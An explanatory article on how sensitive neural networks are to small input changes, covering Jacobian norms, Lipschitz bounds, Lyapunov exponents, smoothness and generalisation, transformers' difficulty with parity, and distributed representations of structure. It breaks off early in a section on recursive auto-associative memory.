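# How sensitive neural networks are to small input changes, and how their representations are arranged

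## What it means for a network to be sensitive to small input changes

An artificial neural network is a function built from many simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function, called the activation function. Training adjusts the weights. A network's sensitivity is how much its output, or the activity inside it, changes when its input changes slightly.

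A network should ignore some small input changes and respond to others. It should normally give a slightly noisy photograph the same label as the clean one, but it should distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", even though they contain the same three words. Researchers use several measures of sensitivity, and one network can score high on one and low on another, so we need to define these measures before making claims about how sensitive networks are or should be.

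### State space and a network with two hidden units

The activations of a layer form a list of d numbers, which is a point in a d-dimensional space called the layer's state space. The point that the network assigns to an input is the input's representation, and the closer two points are, the more alike the representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives an early example in NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk developed one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for vowels and another for consonants, with no single unit for either.

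In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, researchers mostly study the state space of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, called the last-token state.

A much smaller network, which picks out the string AB from AA, AB, BA and BB, is enough for the definitions. These strings are very simple structured items, meaning inputs made of arranged parts, like sentences and trees. With A coded as 1 and B as −1, each string is a pair of numbers. The first hidden unit multiplies the first number by 3, and the second hidden unit takes the second number unchanged. Both are ReLU units, so they replace negative results with zero. The output is the first hidden activation minus three times the second, and a value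 above 1.5 means "AB".

| String | Input | Representation | Output | Jacobian | Norm of Jacobian | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0.35 |
| AB | (1, −1) | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.5 |
| BA | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | −3 | (0, −3) | 3 | 1.80 |
| BB | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 |

Strings that differ in one symbol are 2 apart at the input. In the hidden state space, AA and BA are 3 apart, but AA and AB are 1 apart. The first layer therefore moves AA and AB closer together even though the task requires separating them, and the second layer compensates by weighting the second hidden unit more heavily.

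### Measures for a single pass

The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Multiplying it by a very small input change gives the output change. The network above has two inputs and one output, so its Jacobian is a row of two numbers. At AA, raising the first input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, raising the second by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.03, and raising both by the same amount has no effect. The norm of the Jacobian is the response in the steepest direction, which at AA is 4.24 units of output per unit of input. For a single output and d inputs, the root-mean-square response over random directions is smaller than this by a factor of √d. That factor is 1.4 here and about 28 for 768 inputs, so a network can be much less sensitive in a typical direction than in the worst direction at the same point.

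The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change among pairs of points in a small neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood shrinks around a point where the function is smooth, this ratio approaches the norm of the Jacobian there. The global Lipschitz constant, usually just called "the Lipschitz constant", is the largest such ratio over all pairs of inputs. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use a theorem that the global constant equals the largest Jacobian norm at any input (strictly, the supremum). Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes Lipschitz continuity as quantifying worst-case sensitivity, and the global constant is the worst case over both inputs and directions of change. For the AB network it is 4.24, although the same network does not respond to small changes at all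 at BB.

The margin is the distance from an input, or from its representation, to the nearest point where the output changes class. The Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on it. At AA the output has to rise by 1.5 to cross the threshold, and it can rise by at most 4.24 per unit of input, so the margin is at least 1.5/4.24, or 0.35. AA's margin equals this bound. BB also has an output of 0, but its margin is 1.5 because the function is flat around it. A small constant therefore guarantees a margin for every input whose output is far from the threshold, but a large constant is little evidence about the margin of any particular input.

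The discussion so far assumes continuous inputs, but symbols are discrete. For a function of bits, the corresponding measure is average sensitivity, the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output for a random input. Let A and B be the two values of a bit, and consider a function that detects the string AB. Either flip changes the output for AB, one of the two does for AA and for BB, and neither does for BA, so the average sensitivity is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1. A function that reports whether the two symbols are equal has an average sensitivity of 2, the maximum for two bits, because every flip changes the output. Average sensitivity describes typical inputs and typical flips, but it does not measure how far apart the representations are before and after a flip.

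### Differences over many steps

Recurrent networks feed their state back into themselves, and a language model feeds each token it generates back into its input, so a difference that is harmless after one pass may grow over later ones. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate per step at which a very small difference grows or shrinks. It is the natural logarithm of the growth factor over a long run, divided by the number of steps, and it is positive if the difference grows and negative if it shrinks. A difference that grows by 10% per step has an exponent of about 0.095 and is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. One that shrinks by 10% per step falls to about a forty-thousandth of its original size after 100 steps.

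Chaos means bounded dynamics in which nearby states separate exponentially fast on average, so a positive exponent alone is not enough. Repeatedly doubling a number has an exponent of 0.69 but is not chaotic, because the numbers grow without limit. Doubling and then dropping the whole-number part has the same exponent but is chaotic, because every number stays between 0 and 1. After about 20 steps, two values that started a millionth apart are about as far apart as two unrelated numbers.

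A recurrent network might have a Lipschitz constant of 50 for a single step and still have a negative exponent, because the exponent averages over the states that the network actually visits. This can happen if those states are rarely near the steep regions, or if the differences between them seldom point in the steep direction. The exponent also describes only very small differences, so it does not determine what happens to two states that start a moderate distance apart.

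### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

Computing the global constant exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Scaman and Virmaux proved the problem NP-hard even for two layers, so an efficient general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating the constant within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. These theorems concern worst-case weights, and the constant may be easier to compute or approximate for trained networks. In practice, though, researchers mostly work with an upper bound and a lower bound.

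The usual upper bound on a network's sensitivity is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm (its largest singular value) is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. These factors multiply from layer to layer, and common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never enlarge the difference between two inputs. For the AB network, the norms are 3 and 3.16, so the bound is 9.5, more than twice the true value of 4.24.

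The excess arises because the layers' dominant directions are misaligned. In the AB network, the first layer stretches the first coordinate most, while the second layer responds most to the second coordinate. The product would be exact only if each layer's most stretched direction came out along the direction to which the next layer responds most. Activation functions can do little to align these directions, since they only scale each coordinate separately. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which one direction dominates each layer and the dominant directions are random. Each activation layer then reduces the real constant by a factor of about π relative to the product, or roughly 100 in total for five linear layers. Real layers are less extreme and their directions are not independent, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism more than it estimates the excess for any trained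 network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the product is also loose because it holds for every activation function that does not enlarge differences, and so does not use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh lie between 0 and 1.

Sampling gives a lower bound on the global constant. The Jacobian norm at any input can't exceed that constant, so the largest norm in a sample is the best lower bound from that sample. Someone who tested the AB network only at AB, BA and BB would report a lower bound of 3.

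Scaman and Virmaux tested how far apart the two bounds lie and which is closer to the true value. They trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer to fit a smooth random function of two variables, because a fine grid can search nearly all of a two-dimensional input space.

| Layers | Largest norm at data points | Grid search (close to the true value) | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|
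| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 33.04 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 7.1 | 134.4 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.51 | 294.6 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 19,248 |

For a ten-layer network, the sampled value is too low by a factor of 1.7, and the product is too high by a factor of more than 1,000. A refinement by the same two researchers treats neighbouring layers in pairs and lowers the upper bound to 2,463, which is still far above the grid search value.

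Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found the same pattern and an explanation for it. They trained a classifier on three overlapping classes in a square. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the whole square, against a product bound of 389.1. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and since the training points lay close to those boundaries, sampling there found nearly the steepest place. (The overlap was part of the design. With widely separated classes the training points could all lie on flat ground and sampling might do much worse.)

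For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the lower and upper bounds. A grid search of the input space is infeasible, so they looked for steeper points using ResNet18, a smaller classifier of the same family. They measured the Jacobian norm at blends of the 1,000 images where it was highest, and it rose by less than a factor of two. This makes it plausible that sampling comes close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest Jacobian norm on or near realistic inputs. It is weaker evidence about the global constant, because blends of photographs cover a tiny part of the space of possible images.

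Standard self-attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information between token positions, has no finite global Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the attention operation and limited the weights so that a finite bound existed. For the 145-million-parameter model that matched the accuracy of their unconstrained baseline, the upper bound was 10²⁶⁴, but the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. This is only indirect evidence about sensitivity, but it suggests that the model operates far from the worst case the bound allows.

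A network's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on whether one takes the mean or the maximum gradient. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, measured how strongly the prediction error of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, responds to small changes in the vectors that encode its input tokens. Nearly all tokens had gradients below 0.02, but a very small number had much larger ones, and these alone produced the spikes in the sampled maximum.

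### How many items fit before they crowd

Geometry alone forces some sensitivity on a network if it has to keep many items apart in few dimensions. Suppose a network represents N items as points in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and no two points are closer than a gap ε. Put a small ball of radius ε/2 around every point. The small balls do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so

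N × (ε/2)^d ≤ (1 + ε/2)^d.

Taking the d-th root of both sides and rearranging gives a limit on the gap:

ε ≤ 2 / (N^(1/d) − 1).

The closest pair is at most this far apart, however the network arranges the points. Suppose a later layer must map that pair to outputs one unit apart. The ratio of output change to input change for the pair is then at least 1/ε, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at least (N^(1/d) − 1)/2.

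With a million items in two dimensions, N^(1/d) is 1,000, so the smallest gap is at most about 0.002 and the constant must be at least about 500. In ten dimensions, N^(1/d) is 3.98, the limit on the gap rises to about 0.67, and the constant only has to be at least about 1.5. In 20 dimensions, the limit is uninformative, because two points in a ball of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart. The limit is below 2 only when N exceeds 2^d, and 2²⁰ is already slightly more than a million.

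Language models have far wider layers than that. The smallest version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions. For 10¹⁰⁰ items in 768 dimensions, the formula allows a gap of up to 5.7, which is no restriction because the unit ball is only 2 across. To show that this many points can actually stay apart, we need a lower bound on how many fit. *Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Robust Statistical Learning under Infinite Variance Assumption* (2022) quotes a result from a textbook by Roman Vershynin that covering the unit ball with balls of radius ε takes at least (1/ε)^d balls. If we keep adding points to the unit ball, each at least ε from all earlier ones, until no more fit, then every place in the ball lies within ε of some point. Balls of radius ε around the points therefore cover the unit ball, so there must be at least (1/ε)^d points.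 Setting this number to 10¹⁰⁰ gives ε = 0.74, so 10¹⁰⁰ items can all sit at least 0.74 apart.

So if representations in a 768-dimensional state space crowd together, the number of items is not the reason. Training may have confined them to a few directions, and the ten-dimensional formula applies to points that fill only ten dimensions, however wide the layer is. The inputs may also resemble each other. Superposition, which is the storage of more features than a space has dimensions along directions that are not at right angles, may contribute too. Distances also have to be judged against the spread of the vectors. In a ball of radius 100, every gap is 100 times larger than in a ball of radius 1, and the constant required of the later map is 100 times smaller, so a raw distance between two activation vectors means little unless we know how widely the vectors are spread.

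Crowding is also harmless unless near items need different outputs. Take a million points in the plane again, half of them to the left of −0.25 on the first coordinate and half to the right of 0.25, and suppose that the left half needs the output 0 and the right half the output 1. A plain ramp between the two groups does this with a Lipschitz constant of 2. Neighbours within each group may lie a thousandth apart or a billionth apart, and it makes no difference. The constant of 500 arises only when the task separates the closest pair. Whether real tasks do this often is an empirical matter, and sentences that share their words but differ in arrangement are obvious candidates. (Theorems about networks that fit noisy data give lower limits of another kind, which depend on the number of parameters.)

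### Three views of what sensitivity is for

One view is that networks can handle inputs absent from their training data because they are smooth, meaning that they map similar inputs to nearby representations and nearby representations to similar outputs. High sensitivity would then be mostly a defect, which better training or a better architecture should reduce.

On a second view, the small differences between nearby states encode how the parts of an input are arranged. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, and their states may be close together, but the small difference between them encodes who loves whom. Later processing must be sensitive enough to use that difference, because a network that smoothed it away would lose this information.

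The third view starts from the need for reliability over many steps. Small errors accumulate in a system whose states vary continuously, so reliable processing needs regions of state space within which changes barely affect the output. A network with such regions is insensitive to small changes almost everywhere and very sensitive only at the regions' boundaries.

Experiments can settle part of the disagreement. They can measure how close together the representations of distinct inputs are, and whether the differences between them grow or shrink from layer to layer and from one generated token to the next. They can also test whether the steep directions match the ways in which ordinary inputs differ, or whether finding them takes a deliberately chosen perturbation. The rest of the disagreement is about how smooth a network can be while still separating the inputs it needs to distinguish,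 and how much larger or less accurate that smoothness makes it.

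## The view that networks work by treating similar inputs alike

A network trained on a finite set of examples must produce an output for every other input too. The examples alone do not determine those outputs, because a function can agree with all of them and take any value elsewhere. The smoothness view adds the assumption that nearby inputs need similar outputs. If a function has Lipschitz constant K, its output for a new input at distance δ from a training input is within Kδ of its output for that training input. When K is small, what the network has learned about one input therefore extends to all inputs close to it.

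### Overlapping patterns and the Continuity Principle

The idea was already central to neural network research in the 1980s. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, which give each entity its own unit, with distributed ones, which give each entity a pattern of activity over many units and allow these patterns to overlap. Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, from the same year, describes the benefit as "automatic generalization". When training changes the weights to add knowledge about one concept, this also affects concepts with similar patterns.

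A single linear unit can show how this works. Suppose the patterns for "lock", "fasten" and "banana" are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and the unit's output is a weighted sum of the two numbers. A gradient step on "lock" changes the weights in proportion to the pattern for "lock". If the step adds (0.8, 0.6) to the weights, the output for "lock" rises by 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The output for "fasten" rises by 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the output for "banana" does not change. With local representations, the output for "fasten" would not have changed either, and the network would have had to learn the same fact about it separately. This example depends on convenient patterns. Hinton acknowledged that earlier demonstrations had relied on the experimenter to choose the patterns, and he showed that a network could develop suitable ones itself from a set of propositions.

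Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, call this idea the Continuity Principle, under which a system encodes and processes information with real numbers that can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Following Hinton and colleagues, they hold that knowledge about one vector then carries over to nearby vectors. "Lock" and "fasten" appear in similar contexts, so training places their vectors close together and later processing gives similar results for both. A program that stores the two words as unrelated symbols can't easily carry knowledge from one to the other. Continuity also matters for learning, because training improves a network through many small changes to its weights.

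Mathematical continuity is too weak to guarantee this generalisation. The function sin(1000x) is continuous, but it rises from 0 to 1 while x changes by less than 0.002. Generalising from "lock" to "fasten" requires a function that changes little over the distance between the two words, so whether the view is right depends on how steeply the outputs of trained networks change.

The view that networks treat similar inputs alike can hold even when inputs with similar outputs look different at first. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, observed that networks without hidden units map similar inputs to similar outputs and must use the coding that the outside world provides. Such a network can't compute whether two bits differ, because 00 and 11 need one answer while their immediate neighbours 01 and 10 need the other. Hidden layers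 can give 00 and 11 similar representations. The view is most plausible when applied to these learned representations, where training brings together the inputs that need similar treatment and the later layers respond smoothly.

Smolensky and colleagues do not think continuity is sufficient. "Lockable" is a new arrangement of familiar parts, and a system must combine the meanings of "lock" and "-able" to understand it. "Unlockable" is harder because it can mean "not able to be locked" or "able to be unlocked". Both meanings have the same spelling, so no measure of distance between spellings can separate them.

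They illustrated the problem with a task in which networks copy five digits. The training set contained no sequence with a 1 in position 1, a 2 in position 2 and so on, so the test required putting a familiar digit in a place where the network had never seen it. They compared an LSTM (a recurrent network that was standard before transformers), a transformer, and a modified transformer that represents structure explicitly. The more compositional structure an architecture had, the better it performed with limited data. All of these networks process continuous vectors, so continuity can't explain the difference between them. (It does not prevent a network from representing structure either: fractal encodings, which the next section describes, do so with very small differences between states.)

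### Smoothness and accuracy in image classifiers

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested whether smoother networks generalise better. They trained thousands of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below, on four sets of small images. For most comparisons they kept only networks that classified essentially all of their training images correctly. Differences in performance between these networks therefore came from the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training images and on new ones.

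The main measure was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities with respect to the input, averaged over test images. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it tracks how strongly the probabilities respond to a small random change in the image rather than to the worst-case small change.

One experiment measured the Jacobian norm of a digit classifier along closed loops in image space. On randomly placed loops, the norm stayed roughly constant. On a loop through three training images, it dropped sharply near each image and rose in between, though less so when all three images showed the same digit. The function was therefore flattest near the data, unlike in Khromov and Singh's experiment with overlapping classes.

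Networks with a smaller Jacobian norm had a smaller generalisation gap on all four datasets, across many widths, depths and training methods. The number of parameters was a poor predictor by comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the network that generalised best had roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the training set.

Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed in a single respect. Correct labels, data augmentation (adding shifted copies of the training images), ReLU units and small training batches each improved generalisation and lowered the Jacobian norm. Random labels often force a network to separate images that look alike, and the networks trained on them were more sensitive, though they still fitted their training sets perfectly. The architecture can therefore produce rough functions as well as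 smooth ones, and how smooth the result is depends heavily on the data.

This is good evidence of a correlation, but the measure mixes smoothness with confidence. With two classes, the slope of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the underlying score. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a confident network looks flat even if its score is steep. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well. They also found some misclassified images with Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, although the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. They attribute the correlation to the fact that small changes to a natural image rarely alter what it shows, and warn against extending it to tasks such as weather forecasting, where small changes may matter more.

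### From flat minima to smooth functions

Training finds smooth functions even when rough ones fit equally well, and one explanation involves flat minima of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss and sharp if they raise it a lot. Training with small random batches and a high learning rate often ends in flat minima.

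Flatness, which concerns changes to the weights, is linked to smoothness, which concerns changes to the input, because the first layer multiplies the weights by the input. For example, if a network has one input x and one first-layer weight w, its output is g(wx). The derivative of the output is g′ × x with respect to the weight and g′ × w with respect to the input, so the derivative with respect to the input is w/x times the derivative with respect to the weight. If w = 3, x = 2 and the derivative with respect to the weight is 0.1, the derivative with respect to the input is 0.15.

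*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) extends an argument of this kind by Ma and Ying to whole networks. For squared error and a training loss near zero, sharpness equals the average squared response of the outputs to the weights. This gives an upper limit on how far small input noise can spread the outputs, and a similar limit applies to the volume that a small region of inputs occupies after processing. The limits also depend on the size of the weights and inputs, so equally flat networks can differ in smoothness. In the paper's experiments on several architectures, including 181 pretrained vision transformers, less sharp networks tended to compress their inputs more.

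Chen and colleagues argue that sharpness fundamentally measures compression and is only indirectly related to generalisation, so they do not conclude that flat networks generalise better. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the function unchanged but can greatly change the usual measure of sharpness. Even measures that correct for this predict generalisation inconsistently. The simplest argument for smoothness therefore cannot assume that flatness improves generalisation. Compression helps when it removes noise, but it can also do harm by removing differences that the task needs.

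More recent work on vision suggests that total sensitivity may be the wrong quantity for tasks that involve structure. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports that the overall arrangement of a model's representations did not predict how well it handled compositions of familiar parts. The study instead considers how many independent input directions an encoder responds to. Two encoders with the same Jacobian norm could respond to very different numbers of these directions. Among the encoders examined, Barlow Twins is about equally sensitive in many directions, while CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE concentrate their sensitivity in a few.

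### Parity and majority

Functions of bits give a cleaner test because we can count their sensitivity exactly. Parity is whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, and majority is whether it has more ones than zeros. In the string 11100, flipping any bit changes the parity. Flipping a one also changes the majority, because it leaves only two ones, but flipping a zero does not. In 11110, flipping any bit still changes the parity, but no single flip changes the majority.

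| Ones in a 5-bit string | Number of strings | Flips that change parity | Flips that change majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

For 5-bit inputs, parity has an average sensitivity of 5 and majority has an average sensitivity of 20 × 3/32, or about 1.9. The difference widens with input length n, because parity's average sensitivity equals n while majority's grows roughly in proportion to √n. At 101 bits, the values are 101 and about 8.

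Suppose a learner gives each new string the answer of a training string that differs from it in one bit. It is right about 92% of the time on majority with 101 bits, but always wrong on parity. If networks generalise because they treat similar inputs alike, parity should be about the worst function to train them on.

### The bias of transformers towards low sensitivity

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, began by measuring untrained networks with random weights. They counted how often flipping one input bit changed the output, mostly for strings of 20 bits. For a function chosen at random from all Boolean functions, about half of all flips would change the output. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were concentrated at very low sensitivity, much more so than LSTMs.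 With the smaller random weights that practitioners use, both architectures had low sensitivity, though it was somewhat lower in transformers.

They then trained both architectures on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. These data contain no rule, so a trained network's sensitivity on other strings has to come from its architecture and the training method. Both kinds of network became more sensitive during training, but once they had fitted every label, the transformers were much less sensitive than the other networks.

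On tasks that do have a rule, the results split as the bias would suggest. Given 30,000 examples of 40-bit parity, transformers struggled even to fit the training set, while LSTMs learned the function easily. When only four of the 40 bits counted towards the parity, so that the average sensitivity was 4, transformers generalised well and LSTMs memorised their training set and stayed near chance on new strings. Transformers learned this sparse parity even with 5–20% of the training labels wrong. (An LSTM can compute full parity by updating a single running bit, which may be why it finds that task easy.)

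Bhattamishra and colleagues do not regard low-sensitivity bias as a direct explanation of success on sparse functions. Transformers also did not generalise well on parity over five relevant bits in strings of 100, even though that function has low average sensitivity. Two further results went against their hypothesis. The advantage over LSTMs disappeared on related tasks with strings of varying length, and transformers did not consistently end up less sensitive on two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment. The bias is well established for fixed-length bit strings, but much less so for language.

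### Why fitting parity requires a steep minimum

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) propose a mechanism for this difficulty. Self-attention computes a weighted average over the positions of the input. If the weights are spread over n positions, each bit contributes about 1/n of the average, so its effect shrinks as the string gets longer. Attention can avoid this by concentrating on a single position, which lets a transformer output the first bit of a long string. But this doesn't help with parity, which depends on every bit.

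Something must therefore amplify the small differences. Large weights can do this, but with fixed weights the main candidate is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Small differences become large when the standard deviation is tiny. Hahn and Rofin prove that the average squared amplification, multiplied by a constant that depends on the weights, must be at least about the average sensitivity divided by √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For majority, this ratio stays roughly constant as strings get longer. For parity, it grows like √n, so either the weights or the amplification must grow too.

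A network that relies on strong amplification by layer normalisation can lose most of that sensitivity when its weights change slightly. For example, if the coordinates of a vector have a standard deviation of 0.001, layer normalisation magnifies differences 1,000-fold. A slight change to the weights that adds random variation of 0.01 to the coordinates raises the standard deviation to about 0.01, which reduces the magnification to about 100-fold.

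The main theorem turns this into a statement about the loss. Let the outputs be −1 and 1, and let sharpness be the average squared change in the output after a random change of size ρ to the weights. Hahn and Rofin let n grow without limit and then let ρ shrink to zero. In that limit, for a transformer much wider than it is deep,

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − (a term that becomes negligible as the width grows).

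For parity, the right-hand side approaches 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. So however small a change to the weights is, it typically ruins the answer on long enough strings. For majority, the ratio falls towards zero, and the theorem gives no useful bound.

Hahn and Rofin checked this on transformers trained with strings of 4 to 30 bits, using ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, for reporting the first bit and for averaging the bits, and hardly rose with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of a random 10-bit function. The networks filled in the missing values with a less sensitive function than the original, and a network fitted to this function sat in a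 flatter minimum than one fitted to the original. The mechanism thus accounts for both the difficulty of parity and the bias towards less sensitive functions on random data.

The theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes through it. It also concerns very long inputs and covers only transformers without causal masking, which language models use to prevent a token from drawing on later ones. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, sharpen the theorem in one respect. They count the strings whose output stays the same whichever single bit is flipped, of which majority has almost 2ⁿ and parity has none. They prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has at least polynomially many such strings once inputs are long enough, and they conclude that functions with too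 few are unlearnable.

Their criterion also rules out reporting the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer, yet Hahn and Rofin list this function among those that transformers learn well. Both findings can hold because the criterion excludes nothing at short lengths. In a model 4,096 wide and 32 layers deep, the size of LLaMA-7B, the required number of insensitive strings is about n⁵⁹. This exceeds the number of all n-bit strings until n passes roughly 530, so the criterion can't exclude any function below that length. Practical layer normalisation also adds a small constant to its denominator to avoid division by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that, with this constant, no transformer of the kind they study can recognise any non-constant function, including majority, with a fixed margin at every length. Failing a test that covers all lengths is therefore weak evidence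 that transformers can't compute a function at the lengths people use.

### What transformers can represent but rarely learn

Difficulty in training is easily confused with a limit on what the architecture can compute. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at every input length, whatever its weights. In a single layer, each coordinate of an attention head's output is a ratio of two weighted sums of the input bits. The final answer depends on a fixed number of polynomial conditions on such sums. For inputs of n bits, functions of this type have an average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, while parity has an average sensitivity of n.

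The impossibility does not hold for two layers, as Chiang and Cholak showed with a construction published in 2022. Some of the known constructions relied on features that real models lack, such as position vectors that depend on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer version with ordinary softmax attention and causal masking but no layer normalisation. The lack of layer normalisation is consistent with the argument about amplification, because that argument assumes vectors of bounded size and the position vectors here grow with position. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also count an answer as correct if it scores higher than the alternatives by any amount.

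Weights that compute parity exist for strings of any length, but training rarely finds them for long strings. Chiang and Cholak could not reach their own solution by gradient descent. Training can succeed on short strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned parity on up to 20 bits, and some of Hahn and Rofin's runs succeeded at 25. A bias toward low sensitivity describes what training tends to find at a given length with a given amount of data, and none of these results shows that it is an absolute limit.

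### Writing out intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy for a transformer that is allowed to write down intermediate results. For the string 10110, it can write the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the current bit, so each step has sensitivity 2, regardless of the string's length. Hahn and Rofin prove more generally that following any fixed finite-state procedure this way has bounded sensitivity at every step. When they trained a transformer to write running parities, its sharpness was low and increased little up to lengths of around 300.

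The complete function is as sensitive as before. Flipping the first bit of 10110 reverses all five written entries. But each pass through the network now performs a simple computation, and the written text carries the difference forward to the next pass. The smoothness view is therefore consistent with very sensitive behaviour over many steps, as long as no single step is very sensitive.

### A task that turns on one token

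In the path-star task, the prompt lists the edges of a graph whose arms all begin at one start node, then names the start node and a target node at the end of one arm. The model must write out the arm that leads to the target. If the arms are 1–2–3 and 1–4–5 and the target is 5, the answer is 1, 4, 5. Changing the target to 3 changes the answer to 1, 2, 3. Because the two prompts are nearly identical, a network that tends to treat similar inputs alike might have difficulty with this task.

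Language models trained on this task in the standard way choose the first node of the arm no better than chance, which is 1/D for D arms. Frydenlund (2025) confirmed this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* for small transformers on graphs of only nine nodes. He had earlier conjectured that the task is difficult because it is sensitive to the single target token. Hu and colleagues had strengthened the comparison with parity by showing that parity can be rewritten as a path-star problem.

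Frydenlund's experiments gave the conjecture little support. If dependence on one token were the obstacle, naming several nodes of the correct arm in the query should help, and on small graphs it did. But naming one node, drawn at random from the arm during training, helped more, although the answer still depended on a single token. He regards the results as inconclusive, since the extra nodes may also have added noise.

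His own explanation is that the model is given the correct earlier nodes of the answer during training, so it can predict nearly every node by looking up one edge. Only the first choice requires tracing the arm back from the target, and one token per example is too little guidance for learning the whole procedure. When the named node is sometimes close to the start, the model can train on shorter versions of the same search. Hiding some of the earlier nodes or mixing graphs of different sizes also made the task learnable, although every method failed as the graphs grew.

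A task can depend entirely on one token and still have a low average sensitivity. For example, reporting the first bit of a string has an average sensitivity of only 1. The failure on nine-node graphs shows that a task can be hard to learn without requiring a network to respond to many separate input changes. Changes in training alone made small graphs learnable, so the similarity of the prompts can't have been a decisive obstacle there.

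Intermediate steps helped in this task only when they broke up the right computation. Models easily learned to write the arm backwards from the target before giving the answer. Frydenlund also had them list the first node of every arm with its end node, in sorted order. The models learned to identify and sort the right nodes, but usually not to match each first node with the end of its own arm. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task.

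## The view that structure is carried by fine differences between nearby states

A layer has a fixed number of units, so a network that stores whole sentences or trees in one layer has to represent them all in the same state space, whatever their size. Each item is a single point in that space, and the point's position has to record both the item's parts and their arrangement.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't represent how concepts are arranged unless they imitate a conventional symbol-processing computer. Chalmers objects in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993) that their main example was a network with one unit per concept. Such a network activates the same three units for "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl", so it can't tell them apart. In a distributed representation, the pattern for "John" can vary with his role in the sentence,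 and small differences in activity can change later processing.

### Compressing trees into a fixed number of units

Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* describes a network that stores trees in this way, the recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM). Its compressor turns two vectors of k numbers each into one vector of k numbers. To store a phrase such as "the old dog", it first compresses the codes for the adjective and noun into one vector, then compresses that vector with the code for the determiner. The result has k numbers however many times the compressor has run.

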